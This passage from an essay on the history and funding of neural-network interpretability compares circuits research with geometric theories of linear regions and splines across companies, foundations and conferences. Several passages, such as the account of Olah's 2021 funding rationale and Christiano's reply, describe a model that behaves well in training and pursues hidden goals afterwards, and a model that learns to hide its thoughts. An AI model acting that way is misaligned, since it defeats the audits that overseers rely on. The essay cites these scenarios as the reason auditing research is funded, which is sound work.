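Amodei also wrote openly that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a unique commercial advantage, especially in industries that value explanations. One of his examples was mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. He told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more in interpretability themselves. Goodfire sells to two markets, language models and the life sciences.

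Interpretability also helped to attract staff. Amodei's essay mentions open positions at the end of its appeal to researchers, and Anthropic wrote its 2024 article on engineering for engineers who might apply. A programme that offers meaningful work on a danger many applicants already worry about has an advantage in hiring, though nobody seems to have measured this advantage.

The publicity value is easier to see. Anthropic briefly let people talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of the model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations because researchers had amplified a feature for it. It is hard to imagine a linear region becoming as popular. In 2026 Cammarata claimed, on Goodfire's behalf, that most neurons in modern language models have one main function after all. thezvi collected the reactions in *I Can See Everything*. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought it might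 be "one of the most important single days in deep learning history", while another observer noted that interpretability researchers were calling it fine. thezvi judged it a solid contribution that enthusiasts had overstated. The episode shows that a result can attract far more attention than specialists think it merits, and funders and students see the attention before the specialists' assessment.

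Yet there is also evidence that companies invested in response to results. Anthropic stated in 2024 that its team did not know at the start whether sparse autoencoders would work, and that it invested more in the infrastructure as experiments succeeded. Anthropic was describing its own decisions in a recruitment article, so the account deserves some caution. But it fits the order of events, since the work on a one-layer model came before the expensive work on Sonnet.

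The laboratories' later changes in priorities are stronger evidence, because they involved giving something up. After disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, DeepMind's team moved most of its effort to other work. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, listed its priorities as probes that detect misuse of Google's products, investigations into why models behaved suspiciously, and tools for other safety researchers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now concentrated on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because capable models were doing more of their reasoning without writing it down and real incidents of misbehaviour needed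 explaining.

These changes suggest that companies backed circuits because they wanted safer models and thought circuits were the best way to get them, not only out of habit or loyalty to the people involved. Neither team turned to linear regions or splines, so geometric research gained nothing from their disappointment with circuits. The laboratories also continued to influence the field after their enthusiasm faded. Shah and Farquhar reported that their group had advised more than 70 outside projects in two years, and they believed that its change of strategy had significantly influenced interpretability research elsewhere.

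### Geometers on the payroll

Industry laboratories also employed researchers who studied geometry, including some of Olah's colleagues at Google Brain, who worked on linear regions while he was there. In 2017 Maithra Raghu, Ben Poole and colleagues from Google Brain, Cornell and Stanford published *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*. They counted the region boundaries an input crossed as it moved along a path, and found that the path's image inside the network can grow exponentially longer with depth. In 2018 Roman Novak and four colleagues at Google Brain published *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, which measured both the boundaries and the output's sensitivity to small changes in the input across thousands of trained networks. In a ReLU network, this sensitivity depends on the matrix A_r of the region containing the input. Less sensitive networks tended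 to perform better on new data.

Facebook, now Meta, also employed researchers who worked on geometric theories. Boris Hanin held positions at both Facebook AI Research and Texas A&M University when he and David Rolnick published *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* in 2019. Randall Balestriero, who had developed a spline theory of deep learning with Richard Baraniuk at Rice University, became a postdoctoral researcher at Meta in 2021. In 2022, he and LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, devised a method that forces a network to be exactly linear in a region the user chooses. Balestriero later moved to Brown University. Industry therefore backed geometric work as well as circuits, but these companies do not seem to have set up a lasting geometry team.

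No company appears to have explained why its researchers left linear regions, so the reasons are partly guesswork. Novak and several of his co-authors at Google moved on to studying extremely wide networks, whose behaviour is easier to analyse mathematically. Google kept paying them to do theory, which suggests that they switched because the new problem looked more promising, although outsiders cannot know what their managers encouraged.

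The results may also have discouraged further investment. Hanin and Rolnick showed that the average number of regions along a line through the input space of a randomly initialised network grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, far below the exponential maximum. That made region counts a weaker explanation of why deep networks work. Linear regions also don't describe the attention layers in language models, where the companies were putting their money. If these were the decisive reasons, the companies had no geometry team because the approach had less scientific merit, or at least because they reasonably judged that it did.

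Geometric theory also lacked a sponsor with power inside a company. Balestriero's job at Meta was temporary, and much of his work there was on self-supervised learning, a way of training networks without labelled data. Hanin divided his time between a company and a university. Olah helped to found a company whose chief executive considered his research essential to the company's purpose. It kept a team on the problem through the years when the team could not interpret most neurons. Nobody studied linear regions for as long, so the early disappointing results are weaker evidence against that approach than they would be if a team of 18 had tried and failed.

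## What did funders worried about AI risk pay for?

Researchers without company funding could apply to charitable foundations, a few of which wanted to reduce the risk that advanced AI will pursue goals nobody intended. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was probably the most important of these for interpretability. It had contributed to the *Distill* prize, and in 2021 it invited proposals for research on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably try to do what their designers intended. Chris Olah wrote the interpretability part of the invitation, which explains what such funders hoped to get from circuits.

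### The case for reading a network

*Interpretability* (Olah, 2021) started from the difference between failures that developers expect, which they can test for and train away with human feedback, and failures that nobody has thought to test for. Tests can also mislead when a model behaves well in training and badly in a new situation. In the worst case, the model detects that it is in training, behaves well for that reason, and pursues other goals afterwards, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a treacherous turn. More tests of the same kind would not expose such a model, because it would pass them too.

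Programmers have a milder version of this problem and deal with it partly by reading their code. Olah compared a network's parameters to assembly instructions, the low-level commands a computer executes, which few people can follow. If researchers could translate the parameters into algorithms that people understand, an auditor could look for a dangerous mechanism without guessing which input would trigger it.

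He had some evidence that this could work. Researchers who examined CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, had found neurons for topics including religion, mental health, pregnancy and parental status. They also found that a neuron for Asian culture raised the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured". Work on bias usually concentrated on a few categories such as race and gender, so an ordinary test might have missed some of what they found. But an unexpected association is very different from a plan to deceive people, and nobody had found such a plan.

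Polysemantic neurons made even the simpler kind of audit difficult. In Olah's example, an auditor finds a "female" neuron that excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, and concludes that the model is biased. If a neuron for wheels, women and trees excites a neuron for cars, nurses and waterfalls, the auditor can't conclude much. Olah also admitted that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network. The closest was InceptionV1, where researchers could explain about 30% of the neurons. Funders were therefore paying for the possibility of an audit, so geometric theory should in fairness also be judged by what it could have promised.

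### Could geometry have offered an audit?

In one respect, linear regions allow a better audit than circuits do. The curve detector described earlier has only two regions, so an auditor can prove that its output never exceeds 1 by checking both. Sampling could not prove this, because the cube of possible inputs contains infinitely many points.

The same procedure works for larger ReLU networks. Each region has its own linear map, so researchers can use linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, to find the highest score a forbidden output reaches there. If that score is below the threshold in every region, the network can never produce the forbidden output.

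A large network has too many regions for anyone to check them all, but Hanin and Rolnick's result suggests that an auditor could check every region on a line between two chosen inputs. This would give an exact result for a tiny part of the input space.

Given Olah's argument, a bigger difficulty is that the auditor has to write the failure down as a condition on inputs and outputs. This is possible for a requirement such as "a slight change in brightness must not change the label". But nobody knows how to do it for deception, and a failure that nobody has anticipated can't be written down. Geometric methods might also turn up surprises. If someone used OpenBox on a lending model, for example, the local coefficients might show that the decision depended on the applicant's postcode. But they would not explain how the network used the postcode, or whether it did something different in the next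 region. A funder worried about treacherous turns could reasonably prefer circuits research, which offered some hope of discovering unknown failures in large networks, even though this was much less certain than geometry's proofs about known failures in small ones.

### What the 2021 call asked for

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered each project up to $1 million over up to two years. Academics, company employees and independent researchers could apply. Interpretability was one of four research directions, along with measuring risks, improving human feedback, and making AI truthful. Olah thought successful interpretability work would most likely resemble the Circuits thread, but he wrote that he and the funders were "also open to other ideas" and listed six criteria.

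The table below applies his criteria to three proposals that a geometric theorist might have sent in. The verdicts are a matter of judgement.

| Olah's criterion | List every linear region | Compare the regions around real inputs | Count holes in the data, layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns parameters into algorithms that people understand | No | Possibly | No |
| Prefers rigour about a small part to a looser account of the whole | Rigorous | Rigorous | Depends on the sample of data |
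| Can discover unanticipated algorithms without assuming what they are | Finds regions, not algorithms | Possibly | Finds shapes, not algorithms |
| Works on standard, widely used networks | ReLU classifiers, not language models | ReLU classifiers, not language models | Yes |
| Has a plausible path to full mechanistic understanding | No | Unclear | No |
| Does not grow exponentially with the model or computation | No | Possibly | Unclear |

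A proposal to compare nearby regions would have had the best chance. A theorist could take many pictures of curves and record which neurons switch on or off as each picture gradually loses its curve. If the same few neurons marked the boundary every time, their weights might reveal the rule the network uses. This proposal could have met most of the criteria for an image classifier, but the theorist would have ended up more or less doing circuits research.

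The requirement to turn parameters into algorithms favoured circuits from the start, because it made the aim of circuits research the aim of the whole funding category. The rule against exponential growth in the work required is easier to defend. Olah acknowledged that circuits research might not scale either, and called this its main weakness. His criterion allowed methods that need a great deal of human labour, which people might later automate, but automation would not make a method practical if the work doubled with each extra neuron.

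Other parts of the text were more open to geometry. Olah noted that symmetries could make the circuits in the early layers of a vision model as much as 50 times simpler, and asked whether language models had similar symmetries. He described a network in superposition as a larger network "folded over" itself and asked whether anyone could unfold it. These are geometric questions, although they concern symmetries and internal representations rather than linear regions. He also invited work on modularity, hoping that auditors would then need to check only a small part of a model.

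The application form was probably a higher barrier for many theorists. Applicants had to explain how their results would help prevent specific alignment failures, or otherwise make it less likely that power-seeking AI would take control of the future from humanity. Open Philanthropy promised to examine these answers critically. A mathematician who studied linear regions out of interest would have had little to say in reply. Circuits researchers had a ready answer, and Olah described studying new features and circuits as comparatively low-risk work that reliably gave a fairly interesting result.

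### How alignment researchers responded

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI at the same time as Olah, published his reaction in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021). He called his remarks off-the-cuff and said he was not an expert. He was very excited about the proposed research, mainly because he thought people who understood how a model was thinking would probably notice if it was behaving well only during training. He wanted researchers to concentrate even more than Olah did on very small parts of networks. He thought researchers almost never understood any part well enough for scaling to be the main problem, and that they had a good chance of later automating whatever steps had worked.

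Christiano was most excited by an experiment with curve detectors. The *Distill* researchers set the activations of the curve neurons to zero, which reduced the classifier's accuracy by 3.3%. They then substituted curve detectors whose weights they had written by hand, and recovered half of the lost accuracy. Building a working replacement from an explanation of what a neuron does is much better evidence for the explanation than its plausibility.

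But Christiano also saw that this result was weak. The sample was small enough that the effect might be noise. Zeros might damage a network so much that even a crude substitute would recover half the loss. Curve detectors might also be among the easiest circuits to understand. He doubted that most neurons would have simple explanations, and compared them to a transistor in a computer, which takes part in so many computations that it hardly makes sense to ask what it represents. He also warned that training a model not to show certain thoughts would teach it to hide them.

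Open dissent was rare. Readers who commented on Olah's text on LessWrong questioned a side remark about abilities that appear suddenly in larger models, but none disputed the research direction. One had already begun to reproduce results from the Circuits thread and posted directions to its notebooks, which had been hard to find.

The closest thing to a geometric alternative came from a commenter on Christiano's post, who was measuring how much information groups of neurons share near a single input, where linear algebra is enough for the calculation. In the same exchange, another participant, apparently Christiano, said he wasn't sure what to make of such techniques in isolation and would mostly be excited about them as part of an effort to understand what models are thinking. It was fair to ask this of any method, but the forum's readers had mostly come because they worried about AI. People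 who thought the worry was exaggerated, or that circuits were a bad answer to it, had less reason to be there.

### Who received the money

In April 2022 Open Philanthropy announced the projects it had chosen from its 2021 call. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, a record kept by the foundation's main donor, lists 24 recipients and a total of $16,604,737. It places six recipients under interpretability, and the other 18 worked on other kinds of alignment research. The record does not break down the total by research area.

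One of the six is Surya Ganguli, a Stanford theorist who co-authored Raghu and Poole's 2017 paper on linear regions. An earlier version of Open Philanthropy's list, *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, omits him and gives a smaller total, $14,459,002, so his award may have come later. Neither version describes his proposal, but the award shows that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund people who had worked on geometric theory.

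Open Philanthropy also made separate grants for interpretability, including $70,000 to Neel Nanda for independent research and $737,000 over two years to a group led by Atticus Geiger. The table lists these and other awards. Most of the records come from the funders, and two are Longterm Wiki's copies. A dash means the grant description has no date.

| Award date | Recipient and purpose | Amount | Record |
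|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Projects from the 2021 call, all research directions | $16,604,737 | Good Ventures |
| November 2022 | David Bau, Northeastern University: interpreting language models, two years | $562,128 | Open Philanthropy |
| March 2023 | FAR.AI, project led by Alex Tamkin: a more interpretable architecture | $100,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| September 2023 | Northeastern University: mechanistic interpretability | $116,072 | Open Philanthropy |
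| 2024 | David Bau, Northeastern University: interpreting language models, two more years | $1,095,017 | Open Philanthropy |
| September 2024 | Atticus Geiger's group: research, course materials and mentoring, two years | $737,000 | Good Ventures |
| April 2025 | Christopher Potts, Stanford University: interpretability | $743,500 | Longterm Wiki |
| – | Neel Nanda: independent research | $70,000 | Open Philanthropy |
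| – | EleutherAI: Nora Belrose and researchers she hires, four years | $2,642,273 | Open Philanthropy |
| – | Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, Harvard University: models' internal pictures of users and of themselves, two years | $1,000,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| – | Leap Labs: interpretability methods that do not depend on the type of model | $230,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| – | FAR AI, with Alex Tamkin: interpretability | $50,000 | Open Philanthropy |

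Without the first row, the eleven grants total about $7.3 million. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, received 36% of that and Northeastern University 24%. The three universities together received 48%, so this money helped give interpretability a base outside the companies. The total was small by industry standards, since Goodfire raised almost seven times as much from investors in April 2025.

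Not all of the money paid for circuits research. Methods that don't depend on a model's type are nearly the opposite of circuits research, and Tamkin's project at FAR.AI was to design a new architecture rather than take apart an existing one. None of the grant descriptions mentions linear regions, splines or topology. But the list is a selection of grants that Open Philanthropy labelled as interpretability, and a geometric project might have had another label.

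Smaller grants came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in early and speculative projects. When its parent organisation, EA Funds, announced in 2026 that the fund was closing, it reported more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or less than $43,000 each on average. These figures cover every cause the fund supported, and the share that went to interpretability is not given. Grants of this size could support someone trying independent research for some months. Circuits research suited such grants because a newcomer could study one small circuit in a public model with modest computing power. Theoretical work would have cost even less, so cost alone can't explain why such funders would choose circuits.

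### What funders wanted later

By 2025 Open Philanthropy was asking for different work. It planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research in 21 areas, and its guide for applicants (Open Philanthropy, 2025) marked its favourite topics with a star. One starred topic was using a model's internals for practical purposes, such as steering its behaviour or finding inputs that make it misbehave. Applicants had to compare their methods with the strongest alternatives that do not look inside the model. According to the guide, researchers who tried to reduce bias by adjusting sparse autoencoder features did no better than people who wrote careful prompts.

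Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid concentrating on a small part of the field. It was more likely to fund new ways of finding features than small changes to sparse autoencoders. It asked for studies of features that do not correspond to single directions, and of how the structure of the data produces a particular geometry in a network. An applicant could propose to study circular and other curved representations without defending the original circuits programme.

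Funders also offered money for more abstract theory, including work comparing real training with the predictions of singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn. One suggested project was to explain why networks in practice can be exponentially smaller than approximation theorems require. Researchers who count linear regions have long worked on closely related questions. Another suggested project was to estimate the probability of misbehaviour too rare to find by sampling. In a ReLU network with uniformly distributed inputs, that probability is the total volume of the parts of linear regions where the output is forbidden, divided by the volume of the input space. A geometric theorist could have written a good application on either topic.

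Open Philanthropy required theorists to check their claims against real networks and to show that their work could feasibly apply to systems such as language models. It preferred experiments to mathematics wherever an experiment could answer the question. These conditions were reasonable for a funder worried about particular AI systems, but they put much of the existing theory of linear regions at a disadvantage.

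The 2026 interpretability programme at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, was narrower still. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for methods that detect or reduce deceptive behaviour in language models. Applicants had to aim for tools that outperform methods that have no access to the model's weights. The programme excluded work on the training objectives of sparse autoencoders unless the researchers also measured the effect on monitoring or steering. It also excluded general auditing techniques with no explicit connection to deception, though general auditing had been the goal of the 2021 call.

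Its announcement described supervised probing as the best current method for detecting such behaviour. A probe can work without anyone knowing the circuit behind it, so the change was more than extra circuits funding under a new name. A parallel programme with a wider scope offered up to $5 million for work that included explaining why advanced AI behaves unexpectedly, according to University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences- Science of Trustworthy AI*.

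The British government's AI Security Institute funded a broader range of disciplines. It chose 60 projects, including some in mathematics and learning theory, from more than 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project. The later calls suggest that alignment funders were not permanently committed to circuits, but they came after the field had already grown, so they don't show how open the funders would have been to a rival approach in 2021.

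### From grants to researchers

The most lasting effect of this money may have been on who entered the field. Besides research, Geiger's grant paid for a mentorship programme and free course materials on mechanistic interpretability. In October 2022 the non-profit Redwood Research advertised a research programme in Berkeley, the Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment. The announcement linked to Olah's text, originally a call for proposals, as did a beginners' guide published two months later.

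MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, similarly gives new researchers a stipend and places them with experienced mentors for a period of full-time research. Fellows usually start from problems the mentor knows, learn the mentor's methods and, if all goes well, leave with a paper that helps them get a job. Nanda has been a mentor. The size of a grant is a poor guide to its influence. Nanda's $70,000 grant was less than 1% of the money in the eleven separate grants, yet he went on to lead a team at Google DeepMind and train many others, though he might have done so without the grant.

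Mentoring can preserve a subject's lead. Suppose that each mentor takes five fellows a year and that one of the five becomes a mentor the next year. The number of mentors then doubles annually, so a programme that starts with four circuits mentors has 32 after three years. Limited jobs and stipends make real growth slower, but a subject that starts with no mentors cannot grow this way. Geometric theorists could train doctoral students in universities, though this takes years for each student and requires students who already know the mathematics.

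How much this changed the field depends on what the fellows would otherwise have done. If most would have gone into software engineering or another part of AI safety, the fellowships brought people into circuits research who would not have worked on geometric theory anyway. If some were mathematicians looking for a subject, geometric theory lost potential researchers more directly.

Open Philanthropy also ran a fellowship for doctoral students in AI, whose recipients included Alex Tamkin. In its reading lists for applicants, it acknowledged that it had chosen papers its staff had read or a researcher had suggested, and that papers by people its staff had talked to were over-represented. It expected fellows to find very different work of their own, but a student who began with those lists would have started with a selection that favored researchers the funder already knew.

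### Did the community defer too much to Olah?

Some safety researchers had been sceptical of circuits for years. After DeepMind's team changed direction in 2025, the criticism became personal. Critics argued that the community had bet too much on an approach whose disappointments were foreseeable, because it treated Olah as a genius and he was close to its most influential members.

There is evidence that people trusted Olah's judgement. Open Philanthropy let Olah, the leading practitioner of circuits research, write its criteria for funding interpretability, including those a competitor would have to meet. As Christiano became more optimistic about the approach, he credited Olah with having championed it. He was sceptical of Olah's view that small models are especially hard to interpret, but thought Olah might well be right because he had more experience. Open Philanthropy also relied on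 other advisers. *Leap Labs Interpretability Research* says that the foundation made that grant primarily on the recommendation of an external technical adviser.

One reply is that a few researchers matter far more than the rest, so a community isn't necessarily wrong to pay them special attention. Olah had also published his work where anyone could examine it, and Christiano's support came with a detailed list of flaws in the best experiment, which uncritical admirers don't usually provide. Another reply is that Olah's fame doesn't prove his influence. If language models were going to make people want to look inside networks anyway, the movement associated with him might have grown without him.

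The second reply, that demand to understand models was growing, can explain why funders wanted to look inside them, but not why they wanted features and circuits instead of some other description. Olah's influence on that choice is hard to dismiss, because he had named the approach, led the best-known work and then written the funding criteria. It is less clear whether funders' trust was excessive. In 2021 they could see, as Christiano did, that curve detectors were a small and possibly easy example, but they couldn't know how sparse autoencoders would perform, because no one would try them on a large language model until years later.

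The sums also make a charge of unfair treatment harder to sustain against philanthropists than against companies. Three quarters of the recipients named under the 2021 call worked on something other than interpretability, and one of the remaining six had helped to develop the theory of linear regions. More plausibly, geometric theorists lacked an advocate whom the funders already trusted. Open Philanthropy conceded in its 2025 guide that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones on some topics, and it set a high bar for those topics. A funder in that position tends to rely on people it knows. The best evidence of unfair treatment would be a strong geometric proposal that lost to a weaker one on circuits, but foundations rarely publish the applications they reject.

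## How was geometric theory funded, published and rewarded?

Geometric theorists could apply to the public agencies and private foundations that pay for most university research, so they did not depend on alignment funders. In 2020, three of these agencies and foundations gave a total of $27.5 million for theories of deep learning. Open Philanthropy later gave $16.6 million for alignment research of every kind through its 2021 call. Deep learning theory was therefore not short of money, but only part of the $27.5 million went to people who study linear regions and splines.

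### The naval award

The US Office of Naval Research gave $7.5 million over five years to a team of eight investigators at seven universities, led by the spline theorist Richard Baraniuk, according to Rice University's *Researchers set sights on theory of deep learning* (2020). The award was slightly larger than Open Philanthropy's eleven interpretability grants combined. An earlier report, *Tibshirani Receives Department of Defense MURI Award* (Kish, March 2020), listed $6 million and six universities, so the two accounts may describe different stages of the award.

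Baraniuk said the team would approach the problem through mathematics, statistics and formal verification. The mathematical work sought what he called "local to global understanding", since a single neuron is easy to describe but nobody understands how millions of them fit together. Spline theorists ask much the same question about the cuts that neurons make in input space. The statistical work aimed to predict how well a network performs when its inputs and settings are partly random. In formal verification, computer scientists prove that a system works as intended. Moshe Vardi, a specialist in that field, led this part of the project.

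Rice did not say how the team divided the money. If each direction received a third and only the first concerned splines, spline theory would have received $2.5 million, or $500,000 a year. The figure could be higher, since researchers often verify ReLU networks region by region, and two of Baraniuk's co-investigators, Ronald DeVore and Robert Nowak, also published on ReLU networks or splines. But Ryan Tibshirani's part of the project was about implicit regularization, the tendency of training to reach simple solutions without an explicit constraint. The Department of Defense's *FY2020 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* (2020) lists the project under "Mathematical Methods for Deep Learning", which could cover all of this.

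Acknowledgements show that some of the money funded research on region geometry. In *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, a survey of their work on how networks partition input space, Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024) acknowledged ten awards. These included the naval team award, three more from the Office of Naval Research, three from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and a Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship. The grant numbers suggest that several began in 2017 or 2018. The list doesn't show how much each award contributed, but it does show that spline theory didn't depend on a single grant. Some support for region geometry also came from outside the United States, as *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) acknowledges the Swedish Research Council.

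### Two collaborations on other kinds of theory

The NSF and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and science, each provided half of the other $20 million. In its call for proposals, the NSF (2020) offered two teams up to $2 million a year each. In August 2020 it announced the winners and awards of the full $10 million per team over five years.

Peter Bartlett of the University of California, Berkeley, directed the first team. The team's abstract, in the Simons Foundation's *NSF-Simons Research Collaborations on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning*, lists three hypotheses. The first is that networks are easier to train when they have far more parameters than they seem to need. The second is that implicit regularization explains why networks that fit their training data almost perfectly still do well on new data. The third is that depth lets a network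 represent richer functions by building them from simpler ones.

René Vidal of Johns Hopkins University directed the second team, THEORINET. Its plan included analysis, which covered expressivity, and design, which drew on geometry and topology. But the design work aimed to build networks that capture structure in the data, so it belongs with geometric deep learning.

Neither abstract mentions linear regions or splines, though some of the money may have paid for closely related work. Researchers often count regions to study the effect of depth, and Ingrid Daubechies, a THEORINET investigator, wrote with DeVore, Boris Hanin and others about how well ReLU networks approximate functions. But most of the $20 million went to other kinds of theory, so counting all of it as support for geometric theory would overstate that support.

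This division of the money does not prove that the funders neglected geometry. Classical statistics gave reason to expect that a network with more parameters than data points would memorise its examples and fail on new ones. Many such networks did well on new examples anyway, and a theorist could reasonably consider this more urgent to explain than the number of linear regions. The call also required each team to combine mathematics, statistics, electrical engineering and theoretical computer science, and a team that worked only on linear regions would have struggled to meet that condition.

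### Geometry in a broader sense

The UK's Erlangen AI Hub is named after Felix Klein's Erlangen Programme of 1872, which organised geometries by their symmetries. Durham University (2024) gives the hub's award as £10 million over five years, shared by six universities. The better-known figure of £80 million covered nine hubs, only three of which did mathematical and computational research on the foundations of AI (Erlangen AI Hub, *EPSRC AI hubs*).

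Even the £10 million probably overstates the public contribution. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funded the hubs. Under the terms its parent body, UKRI, published in *Mathematical and computational foundations of artificial intelligence*, EPSRC would pay 80% of a hub's full cost, up to £8 million. A hub with a full cost of £10 million would receive that maximum, and the universities would have to find the other £2 million.

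Michael Bronstein, a leading figure in geometric deep learning, set up the Erlangen AI Hub at Oxford. The University of Oxford's *New Oxford research hub to propel transformative AI innovations* lists four questions for the hub, one of which is whether mathematics can show when and why models work or fail. The others concern hidden structure in data, better learning algorithms, and systems that understand their own limitations. According to the University of Oxford's *Erlangen AI Hub*, the hub worked in its first year with Microsoft Research on the shape of language models' activations under adversarial influences, and with another partner on drug discovery. The Microsoft project applies topological tools to interpretability but does not study linear regions.

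The hub began in February 2024, years after the main groups in circuits research were established, so it can't have affected the early competition between the programmes. But it shows that a public funder was still willing to fund geometry and topology after circuits research had become popular.

### Where geometers published

Geometric theorists also published in prestigious venues. Balestriero and colleagues' survey cites 21 works, ten of which Balestriero and Baraniuk wrote together or with others. Seven of the ten appeared at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR or CVPR, which are among the leading conferences in machine learning and computer vision. Two appeared in journals, the *Proceedings of the IEEE* and *Constructive Approximation*, and one was a preprint. This is one successful group's record, so it is weak evidence of how often the conferences rejected geometric papers, but it is hard to reconcile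 with a claim that they excluded such work.

Geometers could win over conference reviewers with useful tools as well as theorems. One of these papers, presented at ICLR in 2022, used the way a network stretches each region to correct uneven sampling in image generators without retraining them. Another, presented at CVPR the same year, used a related method to improve existing generators.

Other theorists wrote mainly for mathematicians. The survey's bibliography includes articles in *Acta Numerica* and a journal of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics. Such journals can bring a result lasting recognition among mathematicians, but a student who wants to study the inner workings of a language model is unlikely to look there. Balestriero and colleagues tried to recruit mathematicians by including open problems throughout their survey. One problem is to find simpler formulas for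 the angles at which region boundaries fold in networks with more than two layers. The Circuits thread had also recruited newcomers with small projects, but those began with neurons in a particular model.

Two workshops gave geometers a more informal venue. NeurReps, held alongside NeurIPS, covers symmetry and geometry in the representations of brains and artificial networks. TAG-ML, which has been held alongside ICML, covers topology, algebra and geometry in machine learning. *ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology* (Liu, Cole and colleagues, 2023), presented at the second TAG-ML, describes a way to use a network's linear regions to find holes in data.

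Liu and colleagues recorded which neurons were on and which were off for each data point. Two regions share a wall only if exactly one neuron differs between them, so the number of differing neurons gives a rough distance between two points. From these distances alone, they could detect holes in the shape of the data, even with networks trained for unrelated purposes. They called this finding "surprising and interesting" and hoped it would also be useful. A paper with that motive suits a mathematics workshop, but an applicant to Open Philanthropy had to explain how the work might help prevent an alignment failure.

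### What reviewers rewarded

Conferences were more receptive to theorems than to the kind of description that circuits research offered. Nakkiran and Belkin (2022), in *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning*, complained that the main conferences gave too little respect to experiments that neither proved a theorem nor improved an application. Rigorous theory, by contrast, had its own subject area, reviewers judged it on its own terms, and purely theoretical papers had often won best-paper awards. Belkin made this complaint even though he had funding for theory himself, as an investigator in the Berkeley collaboration.

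Nakkiran and Belkin observed that the most recent editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR had no subject area for scientific work without theorems, and that their calls for papers did not ask for studies aimed at understanding existing systems. They also noted that reviewers had no guidelines for such studies and often asked for better performance or a theoretical justification. Their example of work that deserved more credit was feature visualization, the technique that Chris Olah and his colleagues used to produce pictures of what neurons respond to.

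Nakkiran and Belkin's evidence is limited. They described much of it as folklore and gave no acceptance rates. They also argued that the main conferences neglected the science of machine learning because there were many workshops on it. By that reasoning, the conferences also neglected geometry, even though they were accepting geometry papers. *Position: Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (2024) repeated the complaint two years later, but it relied on Nakkiran and Belkin for this point, so it is not independent confirmation.

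If they were right, academic incentives worked against circuits research more than against geometric theory. A doctoral student who spent two years describing the curve detectors in one image classifier would have had no theorem or improved benchmark score to show a reviewer. The Circuits researchers had company salaries and could publish in *Distill*, so they didn't need that reviewer's approval. University geometers usually did, and the safest way to get it was to prove a general result.

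The need for proof also affects which questions theorists ask. Nakkiran and Belkin pointed out that nobody can state a theorem about natural images without defining them precisely. Features are also hard to define. A theorist can define a linear region exactly and prove how many a network may have, but there is no exact definition of a picture of a curve. To learn whether certain regions correspond to curves, a geometer has to run experiments and interpret the results, and reviewers reportedly undervalued such work.

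Theorem-led work can apply to a broad class of networks. *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025), for example, covers all ReLU networks with rational weights and no biases. Without a bias, doubling an input never switches a neuron on or off, so every linear region is a cone with its tip at the origin. Together the cones form a fan. Toric geometry, a branch of algebraic geometry, turns fans into shapes that polynomial equations can describe, so theorists can apply its existing results to networks.

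The earlier curve detector has a bias of −2, which a theorist can replace with a fourth input that always equals 1 and has a weight of −2. The translation then covers the curve detector and every other network of this kind. It does not show that this particular network detects curves, and a mathematician would not normally expect it to.

Funders also valued generality. The British call asked applicants to develop approaches that would suit future systems, not just improve current ones. Imperial College London's *New AI hub aims to unravel the fundamental mathematics behind AI* reports that Anthea Monod, now one of the hub's directors, wanted a common framework to help people understand "the next big AI thing" when it arrived. Baraniuk hoped for principles that would let engineers predict a network's performance before building it. He compared existing practice to putting Lego bricks together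 and seeing what works. These are good reasons to fund theory, and the British call did mention interpretability as a possible subject. But an applicant who proposed to spend five years on a single trained model would have had to explain why the results would matter after the model was obsolete.

This preference for theorems may have led the field to neglect some empirical questions. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) cites more than a decade of research on how many regions networks can have and how to describe them, but notes that empirical studies had not examined how the regions connect to one another and how those connections relate to the training data.

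A simpler explanation, however, is that the methods for listing every region were, as Liu and colleagues put it, "woefully inadequate" for large modern networks. Researchers could study slices of the input space instead, as Baraniuk's group did, but better incentives would not have made a complete listing practical. The group's 2024 ICML paper also shows that reviewers did not insist on theorems. It reported experiments in which regions moved away from the training data and towards the boundary between classes, long after the network had learned to classify nearly all the examples correctly.

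There is less evidence about hiring. Brown University hired Balestriero as an assistant professor, so work on splines did not prevent an academic career, though he had also published on other subjects. According to Oxford, the Erlangen hub's three directors had together supervised more than 200 doctoral students, raised over £100 million and won nine Whitehead, Adams and Leverhulme prizes. Universities evidently rewarded geometers and topologists of their stature, but the directors were at the top of broad fields, and their careers don't show whether a hiring committee would have preferred a young theorist of linear regions to an equally good circuits researcher.

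### The same money, spent differently

The large theory awards provided a lot of money in total, but it was spread over many institutions. The table divides each award equally among its institutions, using the Simons Foundation's list of investigators for the two American collaborations.

| Award | Total over five years | Institutions | Average per institution per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval research team | $7.5 million | 7 | $214,000 |
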